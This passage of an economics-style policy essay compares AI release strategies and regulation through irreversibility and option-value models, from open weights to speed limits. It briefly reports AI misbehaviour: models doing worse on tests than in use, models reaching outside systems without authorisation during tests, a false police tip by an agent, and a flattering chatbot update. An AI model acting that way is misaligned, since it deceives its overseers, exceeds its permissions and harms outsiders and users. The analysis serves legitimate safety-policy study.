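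### Ranking releases by remaining loss

The table applies the rule to six kinds of release, with the possible loss fixed at 4 as in the two-period example. As before, q is the chance that somebody notices harm in time to act, c is the total cost if they do, and R is the remaining loss. The second column lists observations, each from a single episode. The values of q and c are guesses, so the values of R are too.

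| Release | Observed | q (guess) | c (guess) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published all at once | The developer cannot revoke access (gpt-oss) | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Weights given to approved researchers | Leaked after about a week (LLaMA) | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Hosted agent acting on other people's systems | False tip found after 72 days, in a test (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Weights published in stages | Nine months from first stage to last (GPT-2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
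| Hosted chatbot model in long use | Removed, then restored within days (GPT-4o, August 2025) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Update to a hosted chatbot, with the old version kept | Rollback began after three days (GPT-4o, April 2025) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With these guesses, testing before release is worthwhile for weights published all at once if it would catch more than 59 per cent of harmful releases. For the last two rows, testing is never worth the full delay assumed in the example, but a shorter test may be worthwhile, as it would have been in April 2025.

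The middle of the ranking could easily change. The remaining loss for hosted agents would fall from 3.0 to 2.2 if developers noticed nine out of ten harmful acts by agents in time, and would rise to 3.6 if they noticed only one in five. Staged publication deserves its place only if developers can learn from the early stages how dangerous the later ones will be, and they may not be able to, because a small model may be harmless only because it is small.

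The order of hosting and publishing weights does not depend on the guesses. For the same model and uses, hosting should leave no more remaining loss than publishing the weights, because the developer keeps every remedy that open release allows and can also switch the model off. The exception would be if publication helped outsiders notice harm or build defences so much sooner that it outweighed the loss of control.

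The order can reverse when different models are compared, because their possible losses also differ. A powerful hosted model with a possible loss of 100 has a remaining loss of 10.45 even with the most favourable values in the table, a q of 0.9 and a c of 0.5. That is about three times the remaining loss of a weaker model with a possible loss of 4 whose weights anyone can download.

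## Models of AI adoption since 2023: learning by waiting and by doing

While a developer decides about one model at a time, a society also decides, partly through its regulators, how quickly its schools, banks and hospitals should become dependent on AI. Once a school has rebuilt its teaching around a language model, switching off the model does not restore the old lessons. Since 2023, economists have applied the theory of irreversible decisions to this larger choice. They disagree about the right pace, mainly because some assume that society learns about harm by waiting and others assume that it learns only by using the technology.

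### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, in which case a "disaster" occurs at some date and the technology does damage from then on in every sector that uses it. With probability η, a sector using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage continues forever. Otherwise, the sector returns to the old technology at once and escapes the damage. One of their examples is a language model in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after everyone can see that it harms learning.

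In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns by waiting, because the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one will ever happen. If μ starts at 20 per cent and an existing danger has a 5 per cent chance of becoming apparent each year, μ falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and to 5 per cent after thirty.

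Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. Let h be the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N, and λ the yearly rate at which an existing danger shows itself. Leaving out a factor for how well the technology suits each sector, a planner should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

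The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλ is the chance that the disaster strikes within the year, and η is the chance that the sector is then trapped. The bracket is the present value of a trapped sector's losses, which are the old technology's output forever plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4 per cent, growth of 2 per cent for the old technology and 2.6 per cent for the new one, and an η of 0.5. The two technologies start out equally good, and damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors. By year 30, the new technology produces 1.197 for every 1 from the old, so a sector gains 0.197 that year by using it. The chance that a disaster traps the sector that year is 0.13 per cent. If damage would be twice output, the loss from being trapped is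 50 + 86 = 136, or about 0.18 on average. This is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt. If damage would be three times output, the loss is 50 + 171 = 221, or about 0.29 on average, and the sector should wait.

Adoption is slow at first because the new technology is barely better than the old one and the fear of disaster is greatest. Later it speeds up. The damage a planner can accept risking is roughly proportional to 1/μ, and since μ falls by nearly 5 per cent a year, that amount grows by about 5 per cent a year. With these figures, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption takes about 40 years.

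That result depends heavily on η. Other values in the same formula give very different timetables:

| Chance that a sector cannot switch back (η) | Adoption begins | Sectors using it in year 10 | Adoption complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | After 18 years | 0% | After 43 years |
| 0.1 | After 6 years | 14% | After 22 years |
| 0.01 | Within a year | 100% | After 5 years |

If η were zero, every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Making adoption easier to undo can therefore shorten the wait for evidence by decades.

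In terms of the remaining-loss rule, η is the chance that nobody can act in time, and the total loss is zero if somebody can. Assuming zero loss favors adoption, because a real school or bank would suffer some damage before it noticed the problem and changed its systems. Delay is favored by the assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers as quickly when nobody uses it as when everybody does.

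### Faster progress, slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6. The table shows the share of sectors that should be using the technology under their formula.

| Growth of the new technology | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 per cent | 0% | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% |
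| 3.8 per cent | Below 1% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% |

The faster technology should be introduced earlier, in about year 9, because it soon produces noticeably more than the old one, but from about year 22 it should be used in fewer sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, as a better language model would write more persuasive disinformation. The damage in a trapped sector therefore grows with the technology. At 2.6 per cent growth, its present value is 71 times the first year's amount, and at 3.8 per cent it is 500 times. Delay also forgoes relatively little when growth is fast, since most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

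The second figure is so large because 3.8 per cent is very close to the discount rate of 4 per cent. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears. It also disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, since Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner in those sectors.

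These dates are not a timetable for actual AI policy. The growth rates come from a 2023 forecast, and the 20 per cent chance of disaster is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that such values are hugely uncertain, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, each firm counts only the square root of the damage multiple, so it treats damage of four times output as if it were twice output. Adoption is then complete after about 30 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one. A tax on using the technology before any disaster occurs can correct this. The right tax for each sector is proportional to both η and the damage its firms ignore, so a firm that kept its old system in working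 order would owe less. If the regulator cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster.

### When harm shows only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, keeps the question but changes the assumption about learning. Society chooses what share x of possible uses to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period and, if AI is harmful, which has probability μ, a loss of d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share adopted, so society can't learn about the harm without adopting some uses. Gans compares this with learning by waiting, which he calls lab learning.

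Suppose b is 1, d is 5, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. A planner who will never learn anything should adopt AI fully if the probability of harm is below 0.2, and otherwise not at all.

If she learns through use and can withdraw AI freely, she should adopt it fully up to a probability of harm of (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the discount factor. Here that is about 0.32. At a probability of 0.3, for example, she expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. She accepts this loss because she will then know whether AI is harmful and will keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 today.

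If she cannot withdraw what she has already adopted, her expected total is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The first part is what she would expect with no news, adopting x now and everything later. The second is what she gains from learning. A larger x makes it more likely that harm shows itself, but leaves a smaller share, 1 − x, that she can still save. The best x is 1 up to a probability of about 0.12 and falls to one half at 0.2. At about 0.23, it drops from 41 per cent to nothing. (The formulas printed in the January 2024 version give cut-offs of 0.46 for reversible adoption and 0.27 for partial irreversible adoption. The figures here follow from the payoffs the paper describes.)

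A tiny trial would not help a planner above that limit. If the probability of harm is 0.25 and she adopts a tenth of all uses without seeing any harm, the probability falls only to 0.23. That is still above the limit of 0.2, so she would not adopt the rest.

The table gives Gans's conclusions for the four cases, with the best first-period share at two probabilities of harm. A planner is optimistic if she would adopt AI when she expects to learn nothing, and pessimistic if she would not. She is optimistic at a probability of 0.15 and pessimistic at 0.22. In the last two rows, waiting is certain to reveal the truth.

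| How harm is learned | Can adoption be undone? | Effect of learning on early adoption | Harm probability 0.15 | Harm probability 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | More | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | Less if optimistic, more if pessimistic | 73% | 44% |
| By waiting | Yes | None | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | Less if optimistic, none if pessimistic | 0% | 0% |

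Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies to the case in the last row. The argument for speed is strongest in the second row, but even there, if the possible loss were 50 instead of 5, reversible adoption would be worthwhile only up to a probability of about 0.04. The argument also depends on full use being certain to reveal any harm within one period. With an even chance of this, the cut-off would fall from 0.32 to 0.25, and with one chance in ten it would be 0.21, hardly more than without learning.

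### Limiting the damage instead of learning about it

A government can also prepare for harm whose size it does not yet know. Gans suggests spending on computer security, on tools against misinformation, and on a public archive of documents with time stamps that nobody can alter. If someone later used AI to forge a historical record, the missing time stamp would reveal the forgery. The archive is useful only if people build it before convincing forgeries become common.

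Such measures are a substitute for learning through use. Suppose they reduce the possible loss from 5 to 3 in the example where the probability of harm is 0.15. The expected saving from discovering harm after full, reversible adoption then falls by half, from 0.54 to 0.27. The planner has less reason to adopt AI just to learn about it, but more reason to adopt it for its own sake. If adoption is irreversible and waiting would reveal the truth, the same measures raise the highest probability of harm at which she should adopt at once from 0.12 to 0.21. In both cases she has less need to find out whether AI is harmful, because a mistake does less harm.

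Reversal can also become expensive because nobody has developed an alternative. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but engineers chose light-water reactors for submarines, and private companies then used the same design for power stations. By the time safety concerns grew, the other designs had fallen far behind. Funding several kinds of AI research would keep an alternative available, but in this second model it can be better to concentrate on the leading technology until its benefits exceed its harms. Liability for harm is also often better than advance bans in the model. But the model assumes that the possible harm is at most twice the gain from a single step of progress, so it does not cover catastrophes.

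### Testing on a limited number of users

In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. His formal model does not support small experiments, because the best share of users in it is either zero or at least 41 per cent. The recommendation makes sense if the first few users reveal much more than the last few.

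Guerreiro and colleagues build this into their model of trials before general release, which the software industry calls *beta testing*. If a trial has m users, and κ users would be enough to get an answer for certain, the chance of an answer is (m/κ)^α, with α below 1. With α at ½, a quarter of the necessary users gives an even chance of an answer. For a population of N, the best size for a trial is

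m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Λ is the expected later gain per person from deciding with better information, divided by the expected net harm now from each extra person in the trial.

Suppose a country has a million people, 100,000 users would settle the question, and Λ is 0.1. With α at ½, the trial should have 25,000 users. If the harm to each participant doubles, Λ and the term in brackets both fall by half. Because that term is squared, the best trial has a quarter as many users, or 6,250.

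Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and that nobody else can observe its beliefs. Suppose a release would earn the developer 1, and the regulator sees a 20 per cent chance that it would cause others a loss of 10, which is an expected loss of 2. If the developer has to pay for the harm but thinks the chance is only 5 per cent, it expects to pay 0.5 and releases the model. The regulator could charge a tax in advance that corrects for this optimism, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The regulator can avoid both problems by limiting the number of users in the first period and then deciding whether to approve or withdraw the model.

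This conclusion was not in the paper's first version, from November 2023. In that version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result if testing was cheap. The current version measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is the one who is wrong, the same rules will hold back safe products.

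Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer can withdraw the model after the trial. If a release is irreversible, they give the second period no weight, so the regulator should allow releases with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. Irreversibility alone doesn't require this rule, because even if 25,000 people kept the model forever, what happened to them could still inform the decision about everyone else. The rule does fit open weights, because a trial group can pass copies on, as happened with LLaMA. For hosted models, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about risks before wider use.

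### What tests before release find

Tests work best for finding out what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings for dangerous capabilities, or that they could not rule out finding such capabilities with further tests. They strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for misuse. This is learning by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's sense, and it covers some of the harms that would be hardest to undo.

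The evidence is still incomplete, because models sometimes perform worse in tests than outside them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that predicting real harm from measured ability remains difficult. It also notes that few tests involve several AI systems acting together or a representative number of people.

In the economic models of learning by waiting, the only drawback is lost time, but a careless test of a dangerous AI model can also expose outsiders to harm before any release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

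Tests are less reliable for predicting how a model will behave with ordinary users. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had passed a trial much like the ones that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. OpenAI says it judged the trial by users' ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the model. Those measures could not expose flattery, however many people took part, because people often like it. One of the changes in training had rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly. The company's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery.

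OpenAI then began adding tests for flattery to its release process. After use had revealed the problem, the company could check for it before release. A harm first discovered through learning by doing can therefore be found later through learning by waiting, although the first users have already been harmed.

Some harms that seem detectable only through real use can be found before release with a better test. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. The researchers found the errors in an experiment, so a developer could have done the same before release, although the report takes the study as a sign that some harms appear only afterward. The report's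 other example is stronger evidence of what real use adds to testing. Among more than 300,000 real interactions, models with good scores on medical tests gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Developers have begun to use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. This avoids the weaknesses of ordinary tests, which are often unlike real use and easy for a model to recognise as tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, for GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, and also found hidden misbehaviour.

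The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At that rate, a service that answered 100 million messages a day would produce 500 examples a day, so a harm too rare for the simulation to measure can still affect many people. Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. Each replay ends with the new model's reply, so it cannot show how a person would respond or how they would change over months of use.

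### Harms that take months

Some people may come to depend emotionally on a model, and others may lose skills they no longer practise. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that such harms build up over months of interaction and that fixed tests of a model's answers cannot detect them even in principle. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds failures that affect groups missing from the early users, which a small trial could also overlook. Gans expects research before release to miss changes in how people behave once everybody has the technology. For example, a generative model may discourage students by making school assessment harder, but it may also give them new ways to learn, and a short study would not show which effect was larger.

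Using AI does not automatically reveal these harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their AI systems for accuracy, changes in performance and misuse, and that 9 per cent of small firms do. Only 9 per cent of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. Where monitoring is this limited, Gans's argument for early adoption is weak, because the planner takes the risk but gets little of the information.

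The problem gets worse over time if a model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people have used it, as the two GPT-4o cases suggest. Slow harms appear only with both wide use and time, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both in a single economic model.

A developer considering an irreversible release therefore has to estimate how much of the possible harm its tests could reveal. Suppose that, in the two-period example, tests catch every release that is harmful because of what the model can do, but none that is harmful only through long use, and that the two kinds are equally likely. Testing first is then worth 2, the same as releasing immediately. A model that passes still has a one-in-three chance of being harmful, so if the possible loss were 100 instead of 4, the developer should not publish it.

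## Who can afford to wait: competition, regulators and limits on pace

While a developer holds a model back for more testing, a rival may take its market. In the two-period example, a planner who bears the whole possible loss of 4 should wait only if the chance of losing the project in the meantime is below one in three. A developer usually bears only part of the loss, which makes it even less willing to wait.

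Suppose the developer bears three quarters of the loss, or 3. Going ahead is then worth 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, so it will wait only if the chance of losing the market is below one in six. If it bears only half the loss, any chance of losing the market to a rival will lead it to release immediately.

These costs are different for society as a whole. If a rival takes the market, the developer loses the later gain of 6, but users can still get it from the rival. The developer bears the loss from the delay, while everyone the model might have harmed shares the benefit. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model without testing it, the delay doesn't prevent the harm. Even a developer that cared only about the public would then have no reason to wait alone, though it would have a reason to support a rule that bound both companies.

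*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going.

### A race to release

Qi models two firms whose AI systems become better and safer the longer they develop them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market. A firm can release first, or let its rival do so and then take its time. Neither will wait past the date at which releasing first becomes as profitable as following, because its rival would then release just before it did.

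In Qi's numerical example, the leader gets 70 per cent of the market, quality after development time t is 1 − e^(−t), and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, with a quality of 0.91, while the best date for society is 2.64. With two firms, leading at 0.38 and following at 2.40 are both worth about 0.21, so both firms release at 0.38, with a quality of 0.32. If a third firm joins and the two followers split the remaining 30 per cent, the race brings release forward to about 0.17.

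Qi then adds a compulsory delay between announcing a finished model and releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, as it does for a drug under review. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the length of the delay, release on the same date as before, and so sell a worse product. With a delay of 0.19, quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

This conclusion does not follow from the model's own payoffs. The delay postpones the income from leading and from following equally, multiplying both by about 0.98, so the two are still equal at 0.38. The firms should therefore announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with the same quality as before. In the proof, Qi derives this condition but then subtracts the delay without justification. In the example, the delay even helps slightly, because it postpones a release that would do more harm than good this early.

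Qi expects a delay to raise quality if firms can keep improving their models while they wait. But if firms can also choose when to announce, they could announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38, when they would have released anyway. The rule would then change nothing unless the delay was longer than 0.38.

The model also leaves out learning. In it, harm depends only on development time, so nobody can discover anything during the delay or reject a model because of what they find. Qi accepts that a delay could be worthwhile if it screened out bad models.

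A minimum quality standard works best in the model, because a firm that can't release until it meets the standard gains nothing by hurrying. This assumes that higher quality means greater safety, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A real standard would have to measure safety separately from capability. Firms could also promise each other to wait until 2.40, but Qi finds that such promises work only if others can see and punish a breach.

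### Patches and pivots

A developer under competitive pressure can keep some options open by making changes it can undo. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can change its product through a cheap, reversible *patch*, such as further fine-tuning, or a *pivot*, such as a new underlying model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. By these definitions, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a patch, and its replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 was a pivot.

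The firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which changes partly at random. Customers learn about it only from the results the firm publishes. The firm's best policy is to patch when the state falls to a lower limit, pivot when it rises to an upper limit, and otherwise leave the product alone. Abel and Eberly's firm follows a similar rule for buying and selling machines.

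Debt can distort the timing of pivots. The owners of an indebted firm may default rather than pay for a pivot, leaving the expense to the new owner. Buhai proves that the value lost is at most the new owner's expected switching cost, discounted to today. If a takeover is certain in a year, switching would cost 10 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the loss is at most about 9.5. Debt does not affect the timing of patches if a new owner could make them at no cost and default is not close.

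Buhai therefore recommends certifying that developers can reverse changes, for example by keeping old versions and releasing new ones to a few users first. Buhai's model includes no rivals and no harm to outsiders, so it cannot show whether a firm in a release race would pay for this ability. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's merging firm had a reason to make its project harder to undo, which suggests a regulator might have to require reversibility as well as certify it.

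The firm in Buhai's model also stops publishing results for a short, announced period before each change. This pause helps the firm time its changes and does customers almost no harm. A regulator who hoped to learn by waiting would have more reason to object, because outsiders would get the least information just before the change that is hardest to undo. Buhai proposes ways to test for these quiet periods in companies' publications but has not yet run the tests.

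### The regulator's own option

The same theory can support waiting to regulate. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a government that delays an AI law can still pass one later, when it knows where the problems are, but gives up that option by passing one now. Rinehart adds that the US government can act in the meantime, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already apply to AI, and agencies have powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

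Whether this argument succeeds depends on whether the law or the release is harder to undo. Suppose a law in the two-period example would forbid an open-weight release until the news arrives. Without the law, the developer releases the model, which is worth 2 to society. With it, society waits, and if the news is good, the government repeals the law at a cost of c. The law is therefore worth 3 − c/2, so the government should pass it if repeal would cost less than 2. If the government could never repeal it, the law would be worth nothing, and Rinehart would be right.

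If the developer can withdraw a hosted model at a cost of 1, early enough to avoid the whole loss, release is worth 3.5. The government should hold off on the law even if it could repeal it for free. Rinehart's argument is therefore much stronger for hosted models than for open weights.

A legislature can give a law an expiry date, which a developer cannot do with published weights. Laws can still be hard to repeal. Rinehart notes that large technology companies often want federal rules because these reduce their legal risk, and such companies might defend a bad law.

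A law can also remove other governments' options, as it would if Congress barred states from setting stricter AI rules than its own. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposing that a federal AI law be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". States could then add stricter rules if new evidence justified them.

An option to legislate is useful only if the legislature can act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. If harm arrives in one year and a law takes two, deciding to wait is in effect deciding not to prevent that harm. Rinehart holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection achieves little when nobody can reverse what has happened,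 as Meta found when LLaMA leaked.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Waiting was easier to defend for the models of 2024 than it would be for stronger ones, because the harm from each release was probably small. It preserved the government's option to restrict future releases, but the government could not recall weights that developers had already published.

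Monitoring also requires information. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but the next administration revoked it on 20 January 2025, as Qi notes. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, and OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks later. The government could still restrict open weights, but it had given up one source of evidence about when to do so.

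### A cap that moves with the evidence

A government can also let a technology grow but limit its pace. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what kind of limit works best when people learn both by waiting and by doing.

In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful to society, and every increase in scale adds to the benefit or harm. The firm and the regulator learn more as the scale grows and as time passes, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. The two kinds of learning can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used the technology for a long time.

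If society receives v, the firm receives g(v), where g is an increasing, convex function and g(0) = 0. This covers a firm that bears only part of the harm and one that captures an unusually large part of the gain. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any course of action, but it does not know what the firm will learn or what g is. It looks for the rule that gives society the highest expected benefit in the worst case.

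In Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution, the regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes this plan the cap. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying a charge, but cannot exceed it. The cap rises when the evidence permits and stays where it is after bad news.

For a small example, suppose that full use brings society 3 in each of two periods if the technology is beneficial and −2 if it is harmful, with equal chance and no discounting. Let x be the share in use in the first period and p the chance that the regulator learns the truth before the second. Society then expects

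½ + ½x + p(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. The regulator can act on what it learns only for the share 1 − x that it has not yet allowed.

| How the regulator learns | Chance of learning the truth (p) | Best cap in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100% |
| Only through use | x | 75% |
| Through use and by waiting | ½ + ½x | 50% |
| By waiting, with certainty | 1 | 0% |

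When the regulator learns in both ways, capping use at 50 per cent in the first period is worth 1.125, while full use and no use in that period are each worth 1. The cap then rises to 100 per cent unless the news is bad. A firm that bears half of the harm would get 3 or −1 per period, so without a cap it would choose full use immediately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better guarantee, whatever the firm learns and whichever g it has. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no guarantee can exceed 1.125 in the example. With the cap in place, the firm's extra knowledge never makes society worse off on average, because the firm stays below the cap only if it has had bad news or wants to be able to respond to bad news later. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, any reason that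 makes it hold back is also good enough for society. If the firm in the example knew the truth from the start, it would never launch a harmful technology, and society would expect 2.25.

A tax offers no such guarantee. In the example, an untaxed firm profits from further use if the chance that the technology is beneficial exceeds 25 per cent, but society benefits only if it exceeds 40 per cent. A tax can narrow this gap, but the regulator doesn't know how the firm's beliefs will develop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had already studied this problem for learning by doing alone. They found that when no disaster occurs, a firm may become just optimistic enough to continue when stopping would be better for society. Under a constant tax on each unit of research, the resulting loss to society can be unlimited. A fixed entry fee with a hard quota prevents this, and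 the regulator should adjust the quota if it learns too.

A regulator may have reason to change its rule if the firm stalls in the hope of better terms, or if the regulator learns that a case it had guarded against cannot occur. In the second theorem of their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then among the rules with the best guarantee, only the moving cap would never give the regulator reason to replace it. Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same cap, but it may also reward the firm for moving towards that cap. The reward can keep the firm going after bad news, and the regulator would then want to remove it so that the firm would stop.

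The best speed limit can be a cap of zero or 100 per cent, as the table shows, so it need not be gradual. A firm may be too cautious because most of the benefit goes to others, and a cap cannot speed it up. The regulator must know enough about society's gains and losses, and about how it expects to learn, to make its own plan. The model has only one firm, so a government would still have to decide how to apply a cap to several competitors. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

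They do not regard their theory as a general argument for stopping. With hindsight, they say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because stronger models did not cause significant harm and taught people a great deal. But a decision to wait can be right at the time even if the harm never comes.

### The waits of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra was close to what the theory recommends, because the company ran tests while it could still stop the release, and changed its decision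 based on the results.

Two months later, Anthropic announced several delays of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for laws to slow development. Anthropic had already postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

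Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. A 60-to-90-day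 wait would postpone it by about two months if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

These figures measure time gained, but waiting has quasi-option value only if someone learns something that could change a decision. The training delay is mainly for preparation. It may still be worth more than the figure of 2 or 3 days suggests, because releasing a hosted model is reversible only as long as nobody steals its weights.

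The value of the 14-day wait depends on how quickly Anthropic finds faults. The company took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. At that speed, it would miss a similar fault during a wait of 14 or 60 days but find it during one of 90. If staff or automatic monitors read the logs every day, two weeks might be enough, so better monitoring can replace part of a longer wait.

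Amodei calls the proposed waiting period a speed limit. It sets how long a developer must wait before using a model for further research but, unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, doesn't limit how much more capable the next model can be. The agency could lengthen the wait, and if it based that decision on evidence, the policy would be closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule.

A voluntary wait is also hard for outsiders to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have reached a natural break between training runs and would simply use its computers for other work. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees could help settle such doubts. In Qi's model, checks of this kind make promises credible.

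Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time developers need. Amodei thinks they can make the risks very small while continuing to build. He describes six weeks as "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low will take many years of slower development. No company or country has a lead that long, so on Lifland's view the United States and China would probably have to agree to wait.

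### Time to build defences

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, because people can use the time to prepare. Suppose no news will arrive in the two-period example, but defenders can reduce the possible loss from 4 to 1 before a later release. Waiting is then worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, compared with 2 for releasing immediately. This gain is separate from quasi-option value, since the planner releases the model in the second period whatever happens.

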